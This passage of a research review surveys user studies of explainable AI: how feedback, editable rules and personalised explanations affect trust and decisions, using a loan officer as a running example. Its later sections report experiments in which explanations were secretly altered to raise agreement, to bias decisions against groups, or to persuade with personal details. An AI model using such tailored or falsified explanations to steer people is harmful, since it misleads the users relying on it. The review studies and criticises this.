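Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting errors made them more memorable, since people had to work on each picture the system got wrong but could move on quickly from those it got right. If so, a loan officer who had to correct every faulty reason might underrate a system that was usually right.

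The group that corrected boxes did more work than the other group and also believed that the AI was learning. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, separated these two differences by adding two groups, one that corrected boxes but did not expect the AI to learn, and one that only reported errors but did expect it to. The AI's accuracy was 80% throughout. Among the 107 participants, believing that the AI was learning made no significant difference to any measure. People who corrected boxes were more likely to think that the AI had got worse over time.

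Corrections lowered trust in the 2020 experiment. In the 2026 experiment, the difference in trust was not significant and the difference in perceived accuracy fell just short of significance, although Honeycutt and colleagues write in their abstract that corrections lowered trust in this kind of task. The 2026 experiment also reused some of the 2020 data, so it is not an independent replication.

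### Whether it matters if the answer is a matter of opinion

The main claim of the 2026 paper is that giving feedback harms people's impressions of the AI when there is one correct answer, as with faces, but not when the feedback is partly a matter of opinion. Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used an AI that decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook and listed the five words that most influenced its decision. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the AI's answer and rated its list, and some also rewrote the list. The AI was right 80% of the time. It never used the feedback, though the participants who gave feedback believed it would.

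Feedback had no significant effect on trust, perceived accuracy or how relevant people found the words. According to Honeycutt and colleagues, people who choose the most relevant words may feel that they are teaching the AI to think as they do, whereas people who correct boxes feel that they are cleaning up after it. The researchers cite an earlier study in which people who could adjust a system that recommends research papers found the same recommendations more relevant.

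The textbook experiments may not support this theory. Their groups were small, with about 48 people each in one experiment and 31 in the other. If rewriting the list had lowered trust by as much as correcting boxes did in 2020, comparing two groups would have had only about a 60% chance of detecting the drop in the larger experiment and a 40% chance in the smaller one. The textbook AI also gave reasons, which the face detector did not, so the difference in results may have come from the explanations.

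People's impressions of the AI over time also differed between experiments. Its accuracy never changed, but people in both textbook experiments came to think it was getting more accurate, while people in the face experiment thought it was getting less accurate. The kind of feedback can't fully explain this difference, because textbook participants who gave no feedback also thought the AI was improving.

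The email experiments are also hard to reconcile with the theory. Whether an email is about hockey or baseball is a matter of fact, yet correcting the weaker model's labels raised trust. The amount of extra work involved in giving feedback might be a better explanation. All participants in those experiments already had to tell the researchers each email's topic, so correcting the model took little extra effort. Drawing boxes took more effort and kept people's attention on the AI's mistakes. Suggesting words also took more work than correcting a label. It raised trust in the weaker model but lowered people's opinion of its accuracy. No experiment has varied effort and subjectivity separately.

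Almost all these studies also required participants to give feedback. A loan officer who can correct an explanation when she feels strongly about it may react differently from one who has to comment on every file.

### Letting users rewrite the AI's rules

In most of these experiments, people gave feedback without seeing it change the AI's reasoning. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead lets users change a neural network by editing the decision tree that explains it. The system converts the edited tree back into a neural network, so the explanation can reflect the user's criteria without hiding what the AI did.

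The researchers tested it with 43 people from a university on predictions of income, house prices and heart disease. They trained the AI on one part of the data and gave participants guideline rules based on another part, so the AI's reasoning conflicted with what participants had learned. One group could only read the AI's decision tree. A second could edit the tree, and a third could also ask the AI to improve their edited version by adjusting its cut-off values or rearranging its structure.

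| | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy in predicting the AI's decisions on house prices, with its rules visible | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| AI's accuracy on the kind of data it was trained on | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the kind of data behind the guidelines | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |

People who could edit the rules were much better at predicting what the AI would do, and the other two tasks showed the same pattern. This advantage is less impressive than it looks because many were predicting the results of rules they had written; one said, "I know the rule well because I created it."

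Editing by hand lowered the AI's accuracy by 19 percentage points on the kind of data it was trained on, and the AI's suggestions recovered about half of that loss. The edited models did better on the kind of data behind the guidelines, but the overall difference between the three groups there was not significant. Whether editing improves the AI therefore depends on whether the user's knowledge fits the cases the AI will be used on. A loan officer who knows that a local factory is closing might improve a model trained on last year's loans, but one with a mistaken theory about borrowers would make it worse.

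People may prefer their own rules even when those rules are less accurate. In an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, most of the 14 students chose to write rules that made sense to them, although the guideline rules they had seen were more accurate. One student said that the more she concentrated on accuracy, the less she used logic.

Chen and colleagues did not measure trust with a questionnaire, but one participant who had edited the rules with the AI's help mentioned trust. "AI's prediction and my prediction are in line," he said. "I can trust AI's prediction." But the AI was partly following his own rules, so its agreement with him was weak evidence that either was right.

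## Experiments in which the system adapts the explanation to the user

A system can adapt its explanations to a user based on answers to a few questions, a personality test or a record of what the user has done. This saves users from having to edit a decision tree or mark words in ten film reviews, which most people will not do before they start work. The designer still has to decide whether to aim for the explanation the user likes best or the one that most helps the user make good decisions.

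### Favourite features of films and cameras

Some of the earliest experiments used recommender systems, which suggest things to watch or buy. *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2012) reports four studies with university staff and students. Participants first said which features they cared about, such as a film's actors or a camera's zoom, and then read short descriptions of randomly chosen items. One group read personalised descriptions, which mentioned the features that mattered most to the reader. Another read standard descriptions, which mentioned features chosen without regard to the reader. A third group saw only general information, such as whether a film was on a list of the best 250.

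The researchers wanted explanations to give people an accurate idea of how much they would like something. Participants therefore rated each item from 1 to 7 after reading the description, and again after reading Amazon reviews in three of the studies or watching short films in the fourth. If someone gave a camera 4 at first and 6 later, the gap was two points.

| Study | People (all three groups) | Average gap, standard | Average gap, personalised | Rating of explanation, standard | Rating of explanation, personalised |
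|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, first study | 46 | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.50 | 3.09 |
| Films, second study | 33 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 2.72 | 3.31 |
| Cameras | 47 | 1.14 | 1.88 | 2.38 | 3.27 |
| Short films | 48 | 1.78 | 1.69 | 3.51 | 3.21 |

In three studies, people given personalised descriptions had less accurate expectations but liked the descriptions more. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant only in the camera study, and the difference in liking only in the camera study and the first film study. These results are too weak to support Tintarev and Masthoff's conclusion that personalisation clearly did harm in most cases. But the camera study does show that people can prefer explanations that give them less accurate expectations.

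Missing answers don't easily explain the camera result. Personalisation made people more willing to give a first rating. 1.6% declined, compared with 16.7% of people with standard descriptions. The average gaps leave out these cases, which makes the standard descriptions look better. But even if every missing first rating had been three points off, the standard descriptions' average gap would have been about 1.5. First ratings based on personalised descriptions would still have been less accurate, with an average gap of 1.9.

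The standard camera descriptions gave the camera's type, brand and price, which 11 university staff and photography club members had rated the most important features overall. So the study compared each person's own preferences with those of a fairly knowledgeable panel, and descriptions based on the panel's preferences worked better. In the film-review experiments by Lai and colleagues, too, only a panel's input made people significantly more accurate. Neither result is strong on its own, but a new loan officer may well know less than her experienced colleagues about which facts predict repayment.

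Comparing people's ratings of a film before and after they watch it favours bland explanations, because on a scale of 1 to 7 a first rating of 4 can be wrong by at most three points, while a 7 can be wrong by six. A person who sees a favourite actor's name might expect a great film, then find that the actor has only a minor part. In the short-film study, general information produced the smallest average gap between the two ratings (1.09), although people who saw it declined to give a first rating 28.9% of the time. Personalised descriptions may have been less popular in that study because they often named actors nobody recognised, including the voices of cartoon characters.

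These studies provide little evidence about trust. *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2008), an earlier account of the first film study, gives average trust ratings of 2.91 out of 7 with personalised descriptions, 2.56 with standard ones and 2.69 with general information. It reports no statistical test of these differences, and with only 14 to 17 people in each group, they could easily be due to chance.

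One participant's comment suggests that asking for preferences can backfire. This person had named Stanley Kubrick as a favourite director and reported losing trust after reading a standard description of a film that did not say Kubrick had directed it. The loan officer might react the same way if she told the system that repayment history mattered most and then could not find it in the explanation.

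Language models can now refer to a user's tastes in much more detail than these one-line descriptions. Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, report that mentioning films a person has already seen can improve their impressions and make them keener to watch the recommended one, although too much detail can seem redundant. The benefits were greater among people who already trusted the system and used it more. If this holds elsewhere, tailoring may do least for the sceptical users whom designers most want to win over. Wanting to watch a film is also different from enjoying it, and Tintarev and Masthoff tried to measure enjoyment.

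### Explanation formats for a self-driving car

In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues used a driving simulator to measure mistakes more directly. In two studies, people guided a self-driving car through a small city with blocked roads. At each junction, an assistant suggested a direction and gave a reason, and the person chose which way to go. The reason was a sentence, a decision tree or a feature-importance map, which highlighted parts of the view from the car.

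About 30% of the time, the assistant suggested the opposite of the best direction and gave an explanation that included an irrelevant factor, such as the weather or the radio. The researchers told participants this in advance, so anyone who noticed that the assistant suggested turning left because of the radio knew to turn right.

In the first study, 30 people used each format for three journeys. They ranked sentences significantly above maps and decision trees, and accepted wrong advice significantly less often with sentences than with maps. Decision trees took the longest to read, but people made fewer mistakes in a row with them than with the other formats, perhaps because a tree made it easier to see what they had missed the time before.

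The researchers then grouped participants by their favourite format and found no sign that people performed best with that format. Because only 30 people were split among the groups, the study could have missed a moderate tendency. Still, it gives designers no reason to assume that a loan officer who likes charts will catch more errors with them.

### Balancing what people like and what helps them

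For the second study, Silva and colleagues built a system that chose a format at each junction. It kept two sets of probabilities for each person. One set, *d*P, reflected preferences. After every junction, people answered whether they would like more explanations in that format, and formats that drew more refusals became less likely. The other set, *d*T, reflected performance, so formats that people had used when taking wrong turns became less likely. The system combined them as

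*d*B = *λ* × *d*P + (1 − *λ*) × *d*T.

The weight given to preferences, *λ* (lambda), depended on a neural network's prediction of which way the person would turn. If the network predicted the best direction, *λ* was the probability it gave to that direction. If it predicted a wrong one, *λ* was 1 minus that direction's probability. This was meant to give people the format they liked when they were likely to be right, and the format that helped them when they were likely to make a mistake.

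Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver likes explanations written as sentences but makes the fewest mistakes with decision trees. At one junction, the network gives a 70% probability that she will choose the best direction, so *λ* is 0.7. At the next, it gives an 80% probability that she will take a particular wrong turn, so *λ* is 0.2.

| Format | Preferences (*d*P) | Performance (*d*T) | Likely to be right (*λ* = 0.7) | Likely to be wrong (*λ* = 0.2) |
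|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Map | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Decision tree | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The system doubles the chance of showing a decision tree when the driver is likely to make a mistake. But it still picks the format at random, so half the time she would see one that helps her less.

When the network is unsure, the rule can also give preferences more weight even though the driver is more likely to make a mistake. If the network assigns a probability of 40% to the best direction and 30% to each of the other two, *λ* is 0.4. If it instead assigns 40% to a wrong direction and 30% to each of the other two, *λ* rises to 0.6. Setting *λ* to the probability of the best direction in every case would avoid this.

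### Results of balancing

Each of the 60 participants used the balanced system and one alternative, for three journeys each.

| Alternative | People | Acceptance of wrong advice | How well the system suited people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 12 | Lower with balancing (p = 0.02) | Preferences only got better ratings during the task (p = 0.02), with no clear difference afterwards |
| Random format | 12 | Lower with balancing (p = 0.03) | Balancing got better ratings afterwards (p = 0.04) |
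| Performance only | 24 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Always sentences | 12 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

When the system followed preferences alone, people responded more favourably at each junction but accepted more of its mistakes. They also took longer routes.

People may also judge how well a system suits them partly by how well they perform with it. Participants who used the performance-only system did not rate it significantly worse at fitting their preferences, even though it ignored those preferences. Silva and colleagues suggest that people didn't mind seeing formats they disliked as long as they seemed to be making progress.

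Balancing did no better than always giving sentences, the format that had done best overall in the first study. The researchers infer that in a new setting, a balanced system will do as well as the best single format, without anyone first having to find out which format that is. But with only 12 participants, the study could detect only a large difference, so it doesn't establish that the two are equally good. The other results are also fragile. Five of the 20 reported tests comparing balancing with the alternatives were significant. Chance alone would produce about one, but none of the five had a p-value below 0.01.

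Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after using each system. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a result from it, so the study can't show whether balancing raised or lowered trust.

Unusually, the researchers wrote or drew all the explanations by hand, while a separate route planner worked out the directions. An irrelevant factor in an explanation always meant the advice was wrong, and participants knew this. Real explanations seldom contain such a reliable clue. The loan officer would be in the same position only if every faulty rating mentioned the applicant's postcode and no sound rating did.

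The balancing rule also requires the right answer. The simulator had the best route, so it could count wrong turns and detect when one was coming. A bank that knew a rating was wrong could correct it instead of choosing a better explanation format. The bank could still use old loans with known outcomes to learn which format helps each officer, then use that format for new applications. But it would have to drop the part of the rule that responds to the current case, or replace it with a guess about which cases are difficult.

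### Students who skip explanations

Some people would benefit from explanations they don't choose to read. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) tried to help such students using a tutoring program that teaches a method for solving constraint satisfaction problems, in which every part of an answer must obey a set of rules. The program gives students hints and can explain in up to six pages why it chose each one.

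In an earlier study with this program, students with a low need for cognition paid less attention to the explanations. Students low in conscientiousness (dedication to goals and good organisation) learned more when explanations were available, while highly conscientious students learned more without them. Bahel and colleagues therefore looked for students who scored low on both traits, expecting that they would benefit from explanations but tend to ignore them.

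The personalised version changed how the explanations appeared but not their content. The first page of the explanations opened automatically with each hint, whereas students using the ordinary version had to click a button to see any explanation. Students who tried to close the explanations within 27 seconds saw a message about their value, with a prompt to confirm that they wanted to leave.

The analysis covered 20 students with the personalised version and 16 with the ordinary one. The first group looked at explanations for an average of 34.1 seconds per hint, compared with 6.6 seconds for the second. The automatic opening probably caused most of this difference. Ten students saw the box, and seven dismissed it.

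The personalised group also learned far more. Between a test before the session and a test after it, their scores rose by an average of about 70% of the possible improvement, compared with about 20% for the other group. At those rates, a student who scored 10 out of 20 on the first test would score 17 on the second in the personalised group and 12 in the other group.

Such a large effect from changing how explanations appear needs replication, especially since the explanations are mainly about how the program chose its hints. Bahel and colleagues point out that students who spent longer on the explanations tended to learn more (a correlation of 0.5). But this correlation combines the two groups, which differed in both reading time and learning, so it could be high even if reading made no difference within either group. Two students with the ordinary version spent exceptionally long on the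 later pages, and both learned very little.

Students with the personalised version felt they understood the hints better in general. This was the only item with a significant difference in the questionnaire's group on trust and understanding. They also tended to find the explanations more confusing and distracting, though these differences could be due to chance. This version countered what the students would have done on their own, so a system that learned from their clicks would probably have shown them fewer explanations.

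Everyone in the study scored low on both traits, so the results don't show that the personalisation itself mattered. Opening explanations automatically might have helped all students equally. The earlier finding that highly conscientious students did better without explanations is a reason to doubt this, but testing it would require giving both versions to both kinds of student.

Other studies have changed the content of explanations to suit the user. Bahel and colleagues describe a probability tutoring system that explained why its suggestions were useful, and adapted these explanations to whether students mainly wanted to learn or to finish quickly. The adapted explanations improved learning. Bahel and colleagues also describe a simulated system for managing a speech impairment, for which patients preferred less detailed explanations and clinicians preferred more detailed ones. This difference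 supports the suggestion by Nimmo and colleagues that researchers should meet the needs of broad groups first.

### Putting the sentences in a person's own order

A system can also tailor an explanation by changing only the order of its sentences. In *Learning from How Users Interpret*, Munduku and Negre (2026) based the order on how people had written about other things, not on what those people said they preferred.

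The 122 participants first read about four services and activities, including a mobile-phone plan and a meal-kit delivery. Each description covered the same six topics, such as price, travel and availability. Participants wrote freely about what they had read, and software ranked the topics for each person by how prominently it estimated each one featured in their text. The software also moved one pair of topics next to each other if the person tended to mention them together, but this changed only 28 of the 122 rankings.

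Later, the same people read recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert, each with a six-sentence explanation. Each person saw one explanation ordered according to their own profile, one according to another participant's, and one according to the average of the other 121 profiles. A small language model chose the order of the fourth after seeing the person's profile and the recommendation. After each explanation disappeared, participants said whether they would accept the recommendation and answered two questions about what they had read.

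| Order based on | Questions answered correctly | Agreed that they understood | Accepted the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own profile | 86.5% | 63.1% | 39.3% |
| Another person's profile | 66.0% | 32.8% | 41.0% |
| Average profile | 63.9% | 34.4% | 45.9% |
| Own profile, ordered by a language model | 73.0% | 44.3% | 45.9% |

People answered significantly more questions correctly with their own order than with any of the alternatives. Unlike in the camera study, the version fitted to the individual worked better than the one based on a group. The researchers found no reliable effect on acceptance, although, with 122 answers for each kind of order, they could have missed a change of several percentage points.

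The result is encouraging if it holds up, because this kind of tailoring helped people take in the information without clearly making them more likely to say yes. But a gain of about 20 percentage points is surprisingly large for rearranging six short sentences that people could read at their own pace. The scores also partly measured memory, because the explanation disappeared before the questions appeared, whereas the loan officer would normally have it in front of her when she decided.

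The study did not measure trust. Its recommendations also had no right answer, so it can't show whether better understanding led to better decisions.

The study also did not compare these profiles with sentence orders based on people's stated preferences. Munduku and Negre had tested such orders in earlier work, arranging sentences by how important users said each topic was, and found that the effects depended on how much time people had to read. It is therefore unclear whether a bank would gain anything by analysing an officer's old case notes instead of asking her what she wants to see first.

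Reordering the reasons for a credit rating is riskier than reordering sentences about a concert, because the officer may assume that the first reason influenced the rating most. The six sentences about the concert described the event, so their order did not imply anything about how an AI had reached its recommendation.

### Learning a person's ranking of explanations

A system can show people a few explanations and learn their preferences from their choices, instead of asking them to describe what they prefer. *PREF-XAI* (2026) asks a person to rank a small set of explanations in the form of rules. It then estimates how much each quality of an explanation matters to that person, and uses the estimates to score rules the person hasn't seen. In experiments on real datasets, it could reconstruct preferences accurately from limited feedback and find relevant rules the user had not considered.

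*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) tested a similar idea with real users, who chose between explanations of how to solve a puzzle. After the system had learned from 10 choices, people still tended to prefer the standard explanations. The learned explanations did better after 30 choices, though the results depended heavily on how the system learned. People preferred the explanations from one learning method to the standard ones in 70.7% of cases, compared with 44.8% for the other method.

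*AlignXAI*, a 2026 student project by Amare, applied the approach to explanations of predictions, including some about credit. For each case, the system generates 18 explanations with LIME, SHAP and two other methods. It scores them on qualities such as faithfulness and simplicity, then learns how much weight a user gives each quality from choices between pairs of explanations. Most of the improvement came within the first 10 to 20 comparisons for each training case, so a loan officer might have to make many more in total.

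None of these results shows that people trust a system more once it has learned their preferences. Amare's users were simulated, so the project couldn't measure trust. The results from *PREF-XAI* and the logic puzzles are about how well the learned explanations match what people want.

Learning from choices can also make explanations less faithful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the officer's choices imply a weight of 0.2 on faithfulness and 0.8 on simplicity. Explanation A scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.4 for simplicity, while explanation B scores 0.5 and 0.9. Their values to her are

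A: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50

B: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82.

The system would show her B, although it is a much poorer account of how the AI reached its rating. She may not have intended this trade-off, because she can see how simple an explanation is but not how faithful. AlignXAI discards an explanation if another is at least as good on every quality and better on one, but this test would keep both A and B. A bank could instead set a minimum level of faithfulness and use the officer's preferences only to choose among the explanations that meet it.

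## Experiments on whether tailored explanations steer decisions

A system that has learned which reasons a loan officer finds convincing could use them to help her judge its advice, or merely to get her to accept it. Researchers can test how much explanations influence decisions by keeping the AI's recommendation the same, changing only the explanation, and measuring how much people's decisions change.

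### Shifting an explanation towards the user's criteria

People may find advice more reasonable when the explanation stresses factors they already care about, even if those factors had little to do with the advice. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tested this online with 167 people. The three tasks were to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether someone would want another date.

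Participants first made decisions without an AI, and the researchers used these answers to estimate each person's decision criteria. In the main part, participants answered each of 50 cases, saw the AI's prediction and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The predictions were always the AI's own, but the researchers adjusted the weights in the explanation using the formula

*v*(*α*) = *α* × *v*user + (1 − *α*) × *v*AI.

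Here *v*AI is the list of weights the AI gave the factors, *v*user is the list estimated for the participant, and *α* is the strength of the alignment. Participants saw ten cases at each of five strengths, from 0 (the AI's criteria) to 1 (their own). They did not learn about the adjustment until afterwards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI predicts someone's income mainly from education, while the user thinks age matters most. The explanation would show these weights:

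| Alignment (*α*) | Education | Hours worked | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the AI's criteria) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.225 | 0.475 |
| 1 (the user's criteria) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

At 0.75, the explanation makes age look like the main reason for the prediction, although the AI gave it the least weight. Even at 0.25, which keeps the factors in the correct order, the explanation more than doubles the weight of age.

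In the income and dating tasks, people agreed with the AI significantly more often when *α* was 0.75 or higher than when they saw its real criteria. In the dating task, agreement rose even at 0.25. In the recidivism task, agreement did not change significantly, but trust and satisfaction rose, most noticeably when *α* was 0.75 or higher. Yang and colleagues give no trust results for the income and dating tasks in their conference slides, so it is unclear whether trust rose with agreement there.

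The researchers suggest that people stayed cautious about recidivism because the stakes were high. They still see a risk that people who trust a system more will check it less in future, though the experiment did not show this happening.

The adjustment depended on the participant's criteria, not on whether the prediction was correct, so it gave people no obvious help in telling right predictions from wrong ones.

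Closer alignment also made participants more uniformly susceptible to the AI's influence. When a bank has a second officer review difficult loans, a reviewer who tends to question the AI's ratings may catch an error that a more accepting first officer missed. Explanations fitted to each officer's criteria could make both likely to accept the error.

In all 50 cases, the explanation used the AI's criteria, the participant's own or a mixture. The experiment therefore can't show whether the explanations worked because they matched the participant or because human criteria look more sensible than a model's. In their study of sentence order, Munduku and Negre separated these possibilities by showing people explanations based on someone else's profile. Adding that comparison to this experiment would show whether a system has to learn an individual's criteria to have this effect.

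### Sharing a person's reasons but not their conclusion

An AI can also use someone's own values to argue for a choice that those values would not normally favour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* describes an experiment in which 121 people from the US and UK completed a questionnaire about their values, then read advice from three AI advisors on eight everyday dilemmas. In one example, a parent must choose between a promotion and more time with the children. If the parent cares most about the people close to them, the advisors might argue as follows:

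| Advice | Fits the person's values | Uses the person's values as reasons | How often people chose this advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the family time, because being present is how you care for your children | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Keep the family time, because it leaves you free for a bigger offer later | Yes | No | 29% |
| Take the promotion, because the money will help you care for them | No | Yes | 40% |

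Participants chose which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision. The researchers suggest that people may welcome a different view if it is based on values they share.

A simpler explanation is that two advisors always recommended the same option, so people who favoured it had to split their choices between them. If people had ignored the reasons and preferred the other option 40% of the time, the results would have looked much the same. Comparing the first two advisors is more informative because their recommendations were identical. Between those two, matching the person's values made a difference of only about two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54).

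The researchers also wrote replies that recommended the other option for reasons the person did not prioritise, but they did not show these to participants. A fourth advisor giving these replies would have shown whether the third was popular for its reasons or its recommendation. The researchers also inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire, but two people with the same values may still want different things.

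Participants then considered using the same advisors for new tasks, such as screening job candidates or replying to an apology. They rejected all three advisors in 12% of cases when they would only consult one, but in 38% of cases when the advisor would act on their behalf. Participants were therefore often unwilling to hand over a decision, even to an advisor that shared their values.

### Financial advice fitted to a person's life

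An AI has more opportunities to tailor its reasons in a conversation than in a list of weights. In June 2026, ChatGPT gained a personal finance feature that lets users connect their accounts and save "financial memories". In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested whether tailoring reasons to people's personal details changes their decisions when the recommendation and the evidence stay the same.

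The researchers asked 240 US adults with stock market experience to rank three anonymous pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. They chose real companies that people could reasonably rank in any order. Participants then discussed their ranking with GPT-5.4, which argued for a ranking of its own, and ranked the companies again.

The researchers assigned the AI its ranking, rotating through all six possible rankings, and instructed it to defend whichever one it received. In each conversation, the AI followed the same six steps, including comparing the companies in pairs and restating its case. It could use only figures and arguments that participants could also see.

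For half the participants, the AI fitted its arguments to their circumstances and values. Every reply had to mention at least one fact about the person's life, such as their job, age, income or household. It might tell a teacher in her fifties that a company's steady earnings suited someone with ten years left before retirement. Separately, for half of all participants, the AI matched its style to their personality, such as by using exclamation marks and emojis with extraverts. A quarter of participants got both kinds of tailoring and a quarter got neither.

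| | Standard arguments | Fitted arguments | Plain style | Matched style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% | 40.8% | 53.3% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking (at most 4) | 0.98 | 1.48 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Trust in the AI's performance (0 to 7) | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.32 | 5.33 |
| Moral trust in the AI (0 to 7) | 4.98 | 5.05 | 5.03 | 5.00 |
| Feeling influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 | 4.79 | 4.86 |

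Fitted arguments made people significantly more likely to change their ranking and moved their rankings significantly closer to the AI's. They did not detectably change either kind of trust, or how correct, intelligent or likeable people thought the AI was. This is the reverse of the recidivism result, in which trust rose but decisions stayed the same. Testing the system only with a trust questionnaire would have missed the effect on people's rankings.

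The experiment can't rule out a modest rise in trust, because it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an increase of 0.2 standard deviations. An increase of that size would be large compared with the average effect of explanations on accuracy.

Tailoring also had a limited effect on how likely participants said they would be to invest in each company, which they rated from 0 to 100. After the conversation, ratings for the company the AI ranked highest rose, relative to the one it ranked lowest, by about 27 points with standard arguments and 28 with fitted ones. Most of the AI's persuasive effect therefore came from the conversation itself, and the personal details may mainly have mattered when a decision was close. Some of the extra changes in ranking also brought people no closer to the AI's ranking, so the fitted arguments may have led a few people to reconsider for themselves.

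None of the rankings was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that tailoring led people to worse decisions. But the AI argued for all six rankings equally often, so finding its argument persuasive gave participants no reason to think the ranking it argued for suited them better than the other five, as in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule.

Participants who disagreed with the AI most at the start moved furthest towards its ranking, partly because they had further to go, but they considered its ranking less correct than other participants did. Self-described beginners and intermediate investors changed their rankings more often than advanced investors and experts (52.0% against 38.6%), but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. There was no clear sign that the fitted arguments affected the less experienced investors more.

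Other research on personalised persuasion is mixed. Rahman and colleagues cite studies in which political messages that an AI had tailored to particular kinds of voters were no more persuasive than untargeted ones. In larger studies of conversations, the model's training and instructions affected persuasion more than personalisation did. Personal circumstances may be more relevant to an investment than to a political opinion, since someone close to retirement has good reason to want less risk. The participants also risked none of their own money and decided straight after the conversation.

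### Matching how a person talks

Matching the AI's style to the participant's personality had little effect. More people changed their rankings with a matched style, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.35), and they moved no closer to the AI's ranking. Trust did not change either.

This comparison does not prove that content matters more than style in general, because participants noticed the personal details far more than the matched style. On a scale from 1 to 7, fitted arguments added 2.2 points to participants' sense that the AI had tailored its advice to them, while style matching added only 0.5 points to their sense that the AI talked like them. Stronger style matching might have had more effect, and people might also warm to a familiar style over months of use.

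Earlier research also suggests that people can like a style without finding it more persuasive. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Ruijten in which a dominant system was more persuasive but less popular. Matching the system's style to the user's personality improved people's opinion of it but did not make it more persuasive. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025) notes that most research on the tone of AI explanations has measured what people think of the system rather than what they decide, and that tone's effect on those opinions can vary with age and personality. A bank that gave its AI a friendlier tone might therefore please some of its officers without changing how they handle loans.

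### Explanations chosen by predicting the user's response

A system can also predict how people will react to different explanations and choose the one most likely to produce a particular decision. Li and Yin (2024) tested this approach with feature-importance explanations in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They recorded how 272 people responded to an AI's predictions and explanations, then trained a model to predict people's decisions. They used the model to produce new explanations, some meant to help people and others to mislead them.

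New participants judged people's incomes, defendants' risk of reoffending, or whether a text was biased or toxic. All saw the AI's real predictions. Some also saw ordinary explanations from LIME or SHAP, while others saw altered ones. The altered explanations still had to support the AI's prediction overall, but Li and Yin produced them without using the AI's reasoning.

To help people, the researchers steered them towards an answer that combined the AI's prediction with an independent human judgement. This made people significantly more accurate in three of the four tasks. The exception was detecting toxic text, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

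To mislead people, the researchers used explanations that steered them against particular groups. In the income task, for example, the explanations encouraged people to see men as high earners and women as low earners. In three of the four tasks, people's decisions became significantly less fair on at least one of two measures. There was weaker evidence of the same effect in the fourth.

People who saw altered explanations rated them no less transparent or useful than other people rated ordinary ones, and both groups reported about the same trust in the AI. Those who saw altered explanations may have had little chance of noticing a problem, because each person saw only one kind. A loan officer would usually be in the same position, since banks have no reason to show her two sets of weights for the same rating.

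Li and Yin used conventional models from before 2025 and fitted the explanations to people in general rather than to each individual. In the later stock experiment, which used a newer language model, people's decisions similarly changed but their opinion of the AI did not. Untailored explanations can also persuade people, as *The explanation makes sense* (2026) reports for judgements about political bias in news articles.

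Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, defend a gentler version that changes the emphasis of explanations but not their content. In their simulation, participants traded stocks for 45 virtual days while an AI predicted prices and explained its predictions. A separate model calculated how much stock to hold. To guide participants towards that amount, a robot emphasised some explanations by raising its voice, swinging an arm and lighting up its eyes.

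The researchers compare this to libertarian paternalism, the idea that institutions may steer people towards better choices as long as they remain free to choose otherwise. They sorted the 51 participants into four groups by how they had traded. The 16 who followed the guidance most closely earned the most, and the 10 who traded cautiously came second. Another 14 followed the guidance too slowly to avoid sudden losses. The remaining 11 often did the opposite of the guidance and earned the least.

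Fukuchi and Yamada conclude that the system left people free to choose, because their behavior varied so much. But this analysis had no comparison group without the robot's emphasis, so it can't show how much the emphasis influenced people. The researchers also propose adjusting the strength of the emphasis to each user, for example by increasing it when a slow trader needs to act quickly. A system that increased the emphasis whenever people resisted would leave them less of the freedom that is supposed to justify the approach.

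### Whether tailoring is manipulation

Critics could reasonably call some of this tailoring manipulation. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, people accepted more of the AI's advice because the researchers had secretly replaced some of its criteria with the participants' own. The explanation appealed to what participants already believed, without giving them any new evidence that the AI was right.

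A defender of tailoring might reply that every explanation is selective, whether it comes from a person or from LIME, which leaves out most of the input. A model may use hundreds of factors, and nobody would read a complete list. Since some must be left out, showing the ones that matter to the user seems no worse than showing everyone the same selection.

This reply justifies leaving information out of an explanation, but not changing it. Suppose the loan system gave 60% of the weight to debt and 10% to repayment history, the factor the officer cares about most. An explanation that listed repayment history first, with its true weight of 10%, would be selective but accurate, while one that gave its weight as 47.5% would be false, even if it matched her priorities better.

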